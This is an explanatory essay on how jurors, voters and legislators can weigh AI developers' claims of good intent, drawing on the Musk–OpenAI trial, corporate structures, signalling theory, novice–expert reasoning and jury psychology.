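# How Lay Decision-Makers Evaluate Competing Claims of Good Intent about AI

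## What are lay people asked to judge when an AI developer says it means well?

A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Their leaders say that AI could do grave harm and that they build it for the good of the public. This second statement is a claim of good intent, whether the company or someone speaking for it makes it. Rivals and critics make such claims too, usually while accusing the company they oppose of wanting money or power.

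Most people who must act on these claims have no professional knowledge of AI. These lay decision-makers are jurors, voters, members of citizens' panels and most legislators.

### Three developers on why they build AI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary must put someone else's interests first) and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The promise leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals have the right values. In April 2026, its chief executive,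 Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that either "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he put OpenAI on the side of the people.

Anthropic has to explain why it builds a technology it fears. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the decision a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier and not leave it to "developers less focused on safety". Anthropic had earlier argued, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), that safety researchers need large models because many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This research argument would hold even if every competitor had good intentions,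 but the bet depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors. Accepting the bet therefore means judging their motives as well as Anthropic's.

Musk helped to found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and announced a competitor in April 2023. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said that an AI built to seek truth "might be the best path to safety", because a system that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are an interesting part of it. In the same interview, TechCentral reported, he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" and the Google co-founder Larry Page of not taking AI safety seriously. xAI launched that July. In *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, McBride and Metz (2023) quoted Kyle Kosic, who had moved from OpenAI to xAI and thought the biggest danger was that a couple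 of entities would monopolise AI. Altman's 2026 warning is similar but directed at the other side.

All three companies may be sincere, but their claims about one another cannot all be true. A lay person who accepts what one company says about itself has usually also accepted what it says about the others.

### Who decides, and what they decide

Jurors decide narrow legal questions and cannot write safety rules. In spring 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). Much of the early testimony concerned motive, and according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), the dispute over Musk's own motives could be key to the outcome. In some civil cases the jury's verdict is only advisory, so the judge may adopt or reject it.

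Voters choose candidates, and in many US states they also vote yes or no on proposed laws through ballot measures. Their support for AI regulation is linked to whom they trust. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while those with more trust in the government tended to favour regulation. This is a correlation, so trust may make people more receptive to a company's policy preferences, or people who dislike regulation may find companies easier to trust.

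Organisers of a citizens' panel usually choose members by lot, so that the panel resembles the population. The members hear and question witnesses, then write recommendations, which officials are free to ignore.

AI companies are among those who advise legislators on AI rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that his company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now asks for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A legislator can judge that proposal on its merits without deciding whether Amodei is sincere, but a juror in a case about broken promises often has to decide whether the developer was sincere.

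### Ability, benevolence and integrity

A widely used account of what makes someone seem trustworthy comes from management research. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that this willingness depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust and partly on three perceptions of the other party:

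- Ability is the set of skills that lets the party perform well in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any wish for profit.
- Integrity is the party's adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People infer it from, among other things, whether the party's past words and deeds match.

A claim of good intent concerns a developer's benevolence and integrity, not its ability. That omission matters a great deal in AI. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be dependably helpful, honest and harmless, so a company with excellent motives could still release something dangerous. A mercenary company with good engineers and strict outside testing might release something safe.

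People easily draw conclusions about competence from motive, and Musk did so on the witness stand. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked him what he knew about the company's safety protocols, which is a question about ability. According to Axios, Musk answered that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. When Savitt then asked about its "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, Musk asked why it would be a card.

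Mayer and his co-authors use "benevolence" to mean goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, whereas AI developers profess goodwill towards humanity. Someone who loses a job to an AI product may be worse off under a plan that helps humanity on balance, so they can doubt the company's benevolence towards them without doubting its mission. People can also trust one party and not another. For example, a voter may well think a company's executives are self-serving even if its engineers are superb. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, a study of attitudes in 24 countries, argue that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable.

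### Character, structure and record

A character narrative explains conduct by what kind of person or company the actor is. Musk gave the Oakland jurors one about OpenAI's origins. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he testified that Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Savitt drew a rival narrative from Musk's life, implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. A juror could find either story satisfying and still not know who can overrule whom at OpenAI or xAI.

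Structural evidence consists of facts about what constrains or rewards an actor, such as ownership, legal duties, oversight bodies, audits and incentives. Mayer and his colleagues defined trust as not depending on monitoring or control. Structural evidence is largely about monitoring and control, so people need less trust where that evidence is strong.

Three legal arrangements come up often in arguments about AI companies. A nonprofit parent is an organisation that has no owners, must serve a stated purpose, and controls a profit-making company. A public benefit corporation is a profit-making company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. An outside trust that appoints directors is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose some or all of its board.

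The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is the parent of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Its oversight was less independent than these powers suggest, because under the same plan all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The two boards therefore had nearly the same members. OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would leave the Group's board within a year.

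Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing for Anthropic's share sale, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake, not the public, to sue directors for failing to weigh the public benefit. xAI is a for-profit company that Musk's rocket maker, SpaceX, bought in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

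Track record is what the actor did when an earlier promise was tested. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reports that, according to Nevada business records, X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. Anthropic's record is more flattering. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began releasing Claude once competitors had narrowed the gap.

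Some evidence fits more than one heading, and the choice of heading affects how much it seems to prove. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. This is structural evidence about his incentives, because a rise in the company's value would not enrich him as it would a founder with shares. It is also part of his record, since forgoing a stake in such a company is expensive. Admirers can turn it into a character narrative about a man who does not care about money. The structural reading supports the most modest conclusion, that one reward is missing while others remain, including control, fame and any stakes in firms that do business with OpenAI.

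Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax forms for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form it filed in late 2025 omits both "safely" and the words about financial return, and Gioino (2026) reported concerns that the company would play down safety now that it had investors to satisfy. A mission statement is only a claim of good intent, but changing one on a public form is an act, and so is part of the company's record. The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new wording matches the mission in the 2018 Charter and OpenAI may just have returned to an older text. The removal of the words about financial return is more informative to a lay reader, because it came in the same year as a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares.

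Lobbying can be cited as evidence of good or bad intent. Amodei says that Anthropic will put substantial money behind its legislative proposals, partly to show that it is serious. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 protest against the company's "safety branding", accused it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Both sides agree that Anthropic lobbied, but they differ over what a company with worse motives would have done, which the lobbying alone cannot show.

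### Why experts cannot settle the matter

Courts and parliaments often turn to specialists on hard questions, but specialists disagree about the motives of AI developers, as the protest against Anthropic shows. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its organisers published it the day before the company's share sale and that it had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The text accuses Anthropic of both recklessness and self-serving lobbying. Signers who agree on little else may have been endorsing different charges, so their signatures do not amount to a single expert finding. Askell and colleagues, who include some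 of the best-known researchers in AI safety, defend the bet that the signers condemn.

They also work for Anthropic. Such ties are common across the field, and few people know its companies well without having worked for one. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the protest, co-founded xAI. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the protest, had a director, Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI in July 2023 (Salon, 2023). Establishing the Center's role in the protest took some reading, because its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described it as joining a coalition, while its newsletter six days later described it as leading one. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is not an outside judge of OpenAI because he chairs the committee that oversees the company's safety practices. Most of xAI's first dozen staff had worked for Google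 or its AI laboratory DeepMind.

Hendrycks may be right about Anthropic regardless of his past work for Musk, since such a tie does not make an expert wrong. But lay people who want an expert to tell them whose motives are good must first judge the expert's own motives, and the available evidence for that is again character, structure and record.

Knowledge of AI does not reveal people's motives. Before the Oakland trial, Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert witness about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI objected, and the judge limited the testimony. Even with a full answer on extinction, the jurors would not have learned why Musk sued or why Altman restructured the company. To judge those motives, they had text messages and the testimony of people whose own motives were in dispute, beginning with Musk.

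## How much should a claim of good intent count as evidence?

In Oakland, Musk and OpenAI's witnesses described their own motives to the jury. Probability theory provides a standard for how much such descriptions should change a listener's beliefs, which can show when lay people give them too much or too little weight.

Evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. To update a belief, a person multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

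Suppose every developer is either sincere, meaning it would accept losses to keep AI safe, or insincere, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. If 95 per cent of sincere firms and 90 per cent of insincere ones would say "safety first" (all figures here are invented), a sincere firm is about 1.06 times as likely to say it as an insincere one. Out of 100 firms of each kind, 185 would say it and 95 of those would be sincere, so hearing it should raise the listener's confidence that a firm is sincere from 50 per cent to about 51.

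Suppose that a firm gives up a large contract because the customer wants to use its model dangerously, and that 40 per cent of sincere firms and 5 per cent of insincere ones would do the same. Sincere firms are then eight times as likely to give up the contract. Among 100 firms of each kind, 45 would give it up, and 40 of those would be sincere, so a listener who began 50 per cent confident that the firm was sincere should move to about 89 per cent. Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses is a real act of this kind, though nobody knows the true percentages.

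A more suspicious listener, who starts at 20 per cent, should move to 21 per cent on hearing the slogan and to 67 per cent on learning of the lost contract. Keeping the contract does not prove that a firm is insincere, because 60 per cent of sincere firms would keep it too. On these figures, the even-handed listener should drop only to 39 per cent.

Repetition can mislead people who treat each statement as new evidence. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the listener's confidence in the firm's good intent from 50 per cent to about 63. But a firm that has said "safety first" once will say it again whatever its motives, so hearing it nine more times adds almost nothing.

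### When talk informs

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether she has it or not, and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

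Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. An AI developer's claim to mean well fails this test because sincere and insincere firms both gain customers, recruits and friendlier regulators if people believe it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the general result that if the speaker always wants the same response, talk conveys no information in any equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently.

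Many real conflicts of interest are only partial. In the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still roughly convey the truth by naming a broad range that contains it. Under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Farrell and Rabin explain why vagueness helps. If Sally wants Rayco to think she is slightly more able than she is, she will inflate any exact figure. But if she can only choose among a few broad grades, claiming the next one up may land her in a job she cannot do, so she names the right one.

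AI developers and the public share an interest in avoiding accidents that would hurt them both, so a developer's warning that a certain kind of system is dangerous may be some evidence that it is. Their interests diverge over how much profit or speed to give up for a small reduction in risk, so a developer's assurance that it has struck the right balance is weaker evidence.

Promises can also be tested by whether they are what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that the speaker gains by keeping the promise once the listener believes it. Suppose Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and both want to eat together. Her statement is self-committing because she would eat alone if she went elsewhere. If the two instead share a project and each does better by slacking, "I will work hard" is not self-committing. Susan gains by slacking whether or not Roberto believes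 her, and she wants him to work hard whatever she intends.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival resembles Susan's promise to work hard. If rivals believed it, they might share more and race less, and OpenAI could still gain by continuing to compete. Its leaders may have been sincere, and may still be, but the incentives give outsiders no reason to think so.

Farrell and Rabin note, however, that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and they interpret some bargaining experiments as a sign that certain people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A listener who dismisses every claim of good intent is therefore also mistaken, though only by about one percentage point on the invented figures above.

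### Costly signals, reputation and penalties

A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would find too costly to imitate. The theory comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how employers can tell productive workers from less productive ones before hiring them. In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive one is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 in money and effort, and the productive worker 0.5. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After subtracting the cost of education, a less productive worker who studied would keep 0.5 and a productive worker would keep 1.25, while either would keep 1 without studying. Only productive workers therefore study, and employers can identify them by their education even though it does not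 make anyone more productive in this example. The same sorting occurs with any threshold between 1 and 2. Below that range everyone studies, and above it nobody does.

An expensive act is not evidence of good intent if it costs a cynical company as much as an earnest one, as a $100 million gift to safety research does. Giving up a contract can be evidence, because an earnest company would also suffer by keeping it. Its leaders would have to live with what the customer did, and some of its staff might leave. The evidence is weaker if publicity about the refusal brings in enough new customers to replace the old one, since a cynical company would then refuse the contract too. Experiments would be needed to find out whether audiences notice this difference between the gift and the refusal.

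Reputation can also make a claim of good intent somewhat more credible. Spence excluded people who return to a market often enough to have a reputation for honesty to protect, because job applicants rarely return that often. Frontier developers deal with the same regulators, customers and journalists year after year, so a lie can hurt them later. But that only deters lies that someone is likely to expose, and outsiders can catch a company that misreports a test result much more easily than one that misreports its motives.

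A claim is more believable when the speaker could be penalized for lying. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts a doctor's framed degree, which is believable because she faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials, with a telephone message, which is easy to make and can contain any claim. Securities law exposes a company to lawsuits over material misstatements in a share prospectus, such as Anthropic's, while a company blog post usually carries much less legal risk. A reader can therefore put more weight on a prospectus's description of voting rights than on a blog post's. But a statement in a prospectus about wanting to benefit humanity deserves little extra weight, because a court could not easily find it false.

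Penalties do not make people tell the plain truth either. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled speakers who face penalties for lying, such as audits, the effort of falsifying records or their own dislike of dishonesty. Almost all of them still exaggerate. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so a speaker who told the exact truth would seem worse than they are. Claims also bunch at the top of the scale, because speakers near the top have no room left to exaggerate. With stronger penalties, claims come closer to the truth and fewer speakers bunch at the top.

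"Safety first" is a claim from the top of the scale, so nearly every developer would plausibly make it. A lower claim, such as a company's admission that it released a model before finishing a planned test, is more informative. Listeners in Kartik's model know how much to discount what they hear. Lay listeners who have never compared several developers' statements may not, and they may penalise the company that admits a fault.

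### When motive stops mattering

A developer's motives matter less when something else would make it behave well. Let b be the chance that a constraint, such as a regulator's veto or an independent board, holds when a developer tests it. Let m be the chance that the developer's good motives survive the pressure. The developer behaves well if the constraint holds, or if the constraint fails and the motives survive:

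P(good conduct) = b + (1 − b)m

| | Weak constraint (b = 0.1) | Strong constraint (b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives (m = 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Strong motives (m = 0.9) | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Under the weak constraint, raising m from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 27 percentage points to the chance of good conduct. Under the strong constraint, it adds 9. If b were 1, motive would make no difference. Excellent motives can make up for a weak constraint, since the chance of good conduct is 0.91 when m is 0.9 under the weak constraint and 0.88 when m is 0.6 under the strong one. However, an observer can rely on this only if they know that the motives are excellent.

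Suppose that sincere firms behave well under pressure 90 per cent of the time and that insincere firms do so 30 per cent of the time, when it suits them. A listener who thinks sincerity and insincerity equally likely should then set m at 0.6, which includes good conduct from both kinds of firm. Under the weak constraint, hearing "safety first" raises the chance of good conduct from 0.64 to 0.65, and learning about the abandoned contract raises it to 0.85. A listener who learned only that the constraint was strong, and nothing about motive, would reach 0.88.

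These calculations assume that motives and constraints are independent, so that m is the same whether the constraint holds or fails. They may not be, because well-meaning founders may build stronger constraints. Suppose that sincere firms, as defined above, all have the strong constraint and insincere firms all have the weak one. If the two kinds are equally common, the average b is 0.4 and the average m is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.76. The true average is 0.67, because constraints fail most often in the firms whose motives are least likely to prevent bad conduct. In that case a strong constraint both makes bad conduct less likely and is evidence of good motives.

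The formula can also be too pessimistic, because regulators may put the tightest controls on the firms they trust least, so that bad motives and strong constraints go together. A constraint may also depend on the motives it is meant to replace. For example, OpenAI had overlapping boards after its 2025 restructuring, so a pressure that swayed one would probably have swayed the other. Finally, the formula counts only constraints that push towards good conduct, but a duty to investors may be fully binding and push away from it.

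### Choosing between rivals without expert knowledge

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice cannot assess the subject directly. He listed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
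- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Goldman was considering disputes about knowledge, but rival AI developers also disagree about motives. A chief executive knows more than anyone else about their own motives and has the strongest reason to misreport them. Credentials help little in judging motives, because a doctorate in machine learning is evidence of ability but not of good intent.

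Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only experts can check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check. Anthropic's argument that some safety methods work only on large models is esoteric, while a claim about who appoints a company's directors is exoteric. Goldman thinks that when one side rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, a novice has a reasonable but inconclusive sign of superior expertise. Technology executives have a great deal of practice at giving quick, smooth answers, which he warns are a poor guide to expertise because coaching produces them too.

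Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to argue that counting supporters works only if they think for themselves. If a follower would agree with a leader 80 per cent of the time whether the leader was right or wrong, the follower's agreement has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. A developer's employees may be in a similar position if they joined because they believed in its mission. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady (2023) denies that agreement without independence is always worthless, and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason such agreement can count is that people choose whom to follow, and many careful people choosing the same leader may be evidence about the leader. However, novices rarely know how carefully the followers chose.

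A claimant's interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Interests rarely help a novice choose between rival AI developers, though, because each profits if the public distrusts the others. They are more useful for comparing a developer with an outside critic who has no stake in any developer.

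Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Today, only astronomers can assess a prediction that Santa Fe will have an eclipse in 2130, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. Dated promises work the same way. OpenAI gave itself a year to move a second Foundation director off the Group's board. That year has passed, so anyone with an up-to-date list of directors can check whether it did. The promises that matter most are harder to check. OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies only when another project is close to AGI, and by then a broken promise may be impossible to remedy. Goldman also points out that jurors cannot look up the records of the witnesses they hear.

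Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably get from uncertainty to a better-justified judgment in such cases. Anderson (2011) is more hopeful, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe on a scientific question by looking at witnesses' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, and then asking whether the trustworthy ones agree.

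Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, misleading use of statistics, and false accusations against opponents. Her signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a refuted claim without replying to the refutation. A layperson can spot that last fault without knowing who is right, because they can see when an answer ignores the question. Musk came close to this fault when he answered a question about OpenAI's safety protocols by turning to the company's pursuit of profit.

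Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, where they work well. She cites a survey in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also describes a petition against the consensus that claimed 31,072 signers. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher, while six said they would not sign again. The signatures against Anthropic are worth checking in the same way.

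Anderson's criteria are less useful for judging AI developers. Every developer has a conflict of interest, and developers publish much of their safety evidence themselves, without peer review, so these faults do not help a layperson tell developers apart. There is also no consensus about developers' motives that a layperson could defer to. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. A voter can do this by abstaining, but a juror cannot. The criteria are better for ruling people out. Someone who falsely accuses a rival of lying, or who keeps repeating a refuted claim, gives a layperson good reason to discount whatever else they say.

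People do not always use their ability to judge. Anderson reports an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues presented people with highly credentialed writers on climate science. When the writers called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values regarded them as trustworthy experts, but only 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the writers called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. People who dislike big business or regulation may judge AI developers and their critics in the same way, using each of Anderson's criteria to justify what they already think.

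### Where character may be the best predictor

A defender of character can accept this arithmetic but object that it describes the wrong situation. No law or contract covers every case. Inside a frontier developer, a few people decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release, what to tell a regulator who has not asked, and how to interpret a rule that wasn't written with the latest model in mind. They often know more than anyone outside the company and have little time. In such decisions b is close to zero, so good conduct depends almost entirely on m.

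Research on political leaders supports the argument. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied national leaders who died in office, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. It found that economic growth changed when the leader did, and that individual leaders had the strongest effects in autocracies, where they face fewer constraints. If that carries over to companies, the character of the people in charge matters most where founders hold most of the power, as Mowshowitz concluded they will at Anthropic.

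Prakash and co-authors (2019) found something similar in Indian state politics. They compared places where a politician facing criminal accusations narrowly won with places where one narrowly lost. Electing the accused politician reduced growth in the brightness of night-time lights, a stand-in for economic activity, by about 24 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 2.4 points of economic growth. The damage appeared mainly in the less developed and more corrupt states. VoxEU's *The economic consequences of accused politicians in India* attributes this to differences in local context, especially institutions and law.

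The Indian study supports using criminal accusations as evidence about character. Some accusations are false, but they are part of a public record, and a voter can look them up without forming any view of the candidate's personality. A founder's account of why they started a company is supported by much less evidence.

*Leader Value Added*, a study of national leaders since 1950, points out that showing leaders matter in general does little to establish what any one of them contributes. Similarly, a voter may be right that a developer's chief executive will make enormously important decisions and still have no good way to tell whether that executive will make them well.

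How much a lay decision-maker should rely on character therefore depends partly on whether they can change the amount of discretion. Under the weak constraint in the table, m would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.87 to match the strong constraint. A legislator who can strengthen the constraint does not have to find out whether any chief executive is that trustworthy. A voter choosing who will appoint the regulator still has to judge trustworthiness, because the voter is partly choosing whose discretion to rely on.

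## How do jurors decide what someone intended?

Jurors have to infer a person's motive from what that person did, said and wrote. Psychologists have studied this inference in two ways. Experiments on attribution (how people explain someone's actions) test how readily people treat conduct as a sign of character. Jury experiments test how people turn a whole trial's evidence into a verdict.

### Character or circumstances

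Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its author really thought of Castro. They presented the essay as another student's answer to an exam question. For some participants the question told the author which side to take, and for others it let the author choose. Participants then rated the author's attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). These were the average ratings:

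| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Author chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Participants rated the two authors who wrote compulsory essays 21 points apart, half the gap between the authors who chose freely. If they had thought the compulsory essays revealed nothing, they would have given both authors about the same rating. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a belief or trait that matches someone's conduct even when the situation seems to explain it.

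Participants' ratings of the author who had to praise Castro varied more than eight times as much as those in any other group, apparently because some participants took the essay at face value while others almost ignored it. When authors in a later experiment were told to argue one side but wrote a balanced essay, participants tended to think they privately opposed that side. A company spokesman who hedges while defending his employer might give jurors the same impression.

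Readers' tendency to infer an author's views from a compulsory essay may not be a mistake. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, list thirteen papers that reproduced it. They argue that ignoring a compulsory essay makes sense only if everybody obeys such instructions, and in a 1980 experiment by Sherman only about 67 per cent of students did. Suppose that 20 in every 100 students support Castro and would all write a pro-Castro essay when told to, and that 67 per cent of the other 80 would too. About 74 students then write it, 20 of them supporters, so a reader should raise their estimate of the chance that the author supports Castro from 20 per cent to 27. With 85 per cent obedience, the average expected by participants in a 1995 study, the estimate should rise to 23 per cent. With 98 per cent, it should barely change.

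Walker and his co-authors built a model of an unbiased observer along these lines. It reproduced both the pattern in the Castro experiment and the opposite pattern from a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, whose participants knew the author's views and overestimated the pressure on him. Walker's team assumed the strength of each pressure rather than measuring it, so the model shows that unbiased people could give such answers but doesn't show that the participants' answers were accurate. *Blame the Player and the Game* describes a newer bucket-tossing experiment that varied the strength of the person and of the situation separately. People made roughly symmetrical inferences about the two.

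If these researchers are right, jurors may reason well about motive and still reach the wrong conclusion because they misjudge the pressure an executive faced. Few jurors have run a company that needs billions of dollars from investors, so they may not know how many well-meaning executives would have made the same deal. Evidence about how other people acted under similar pressure would help them more than a warning against bias.

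Moral judgment also draws people's attention to character. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people often ask whether a person is good or bad when they appear to be asking whether an act was wrong. The two judgments can differ. In one experiment, participants thought it worse for a man to beat his girlfriend than her cat, but judged the man who beat the cat more cold-hearted.

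In another study, participants imagined hiring an executive. They preferred paying one candidate an extra $1 million in salary to hiring another whose request included a $40,000 marble table. They took the table as a sign of poor integrity and expected the candidate to put himself before the company, so their choice may have been sensible if such an executive would waste far more later. According to Uhlmann and his colleagues, people learn most about character from acts that are rare or require a sacrifice from the actor, and less from acts that several motives could explain. The likelihood ratio rests on similar reasoning. But jurors may guess the ratio from how shocking a detail is, and then give a boastful private message more weight than the contract it mentions.

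### How jurors build a story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors make sense of the many acts described at a trial by arranging the evidence into a story and choosing the verdict that fits it best. They developed this theory, called the story model, from interviews with people from jury pools who had each decided a murder case. *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986) reports the interviews, and *A Cognitive Theory of Juror Decision Making* (1991) sets out the full theory.

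Jurors begin by building a story. Witnesses give evidence out of order and with gaps, which jurors fill using what they know about similar events and how stories are usually structured. They expect a triggering event, a goal, actions and consequences. Hastie and Pennington point out in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that courts rarely hear direct evidence of people's motives, so jurors must often supply the goal themselves.

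Jurors may not notice that they have supplied an intention themselves. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes an experiment in which Pennington and Hastie gave participants a surprise memory test after they had reached a verdict. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the evidence from the prosecution's story. They also "remembered" more statements that were never in evidence, which they could only have inferred from that story. Those who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. A juror who decides that a founder acted from greed might similarly recall testimony about greed that nobody gave.

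Jurors must also learn the verdict options, usually from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Each option lists requirements about who acted, how, in what state of mind and in what circumstances. Jurors find these lists difficult, and scores below 50 per cent are not uncommon in tests of how well they understand instructions, according to Bornstein and Greene's *Jury Decision Making*. Hastie and Pennington saw jurors interpret unfamiliar phrases by picturing scenes. For example, when an instruction on self-defence required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat", jurors frequently concluded, wrongly, that he should never have been at the scene of the fight. In a case about a charity, jurors could similarly take "breach of trust", a legal term for failing in a trustee's duties, to mean letting people down.

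Finally, jurors match their story to a verdict. If the story lacks something that a guilty verdict requires, they should acquit. In the 1986 interviews, people who chose different verdicts understood the verdict options and matched stories to them in much the same way. They had built different stories, so they disagreed mainly about what had happened and why.

The theory gives three tests of a story:

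- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence is how well the story holds together. It combines consistency (the story does not contradict itself), plausibility (it resembles what the juror knows of the world) and completeness (it has all the parts a story should have).
- Uniqueness is the absence of another coherent story.

Jurors accept the story that best covers the evidence and is most coherent. They are more confident when the story does well on both, when no other story seriously competes with it, and when it fits a verdict closely.

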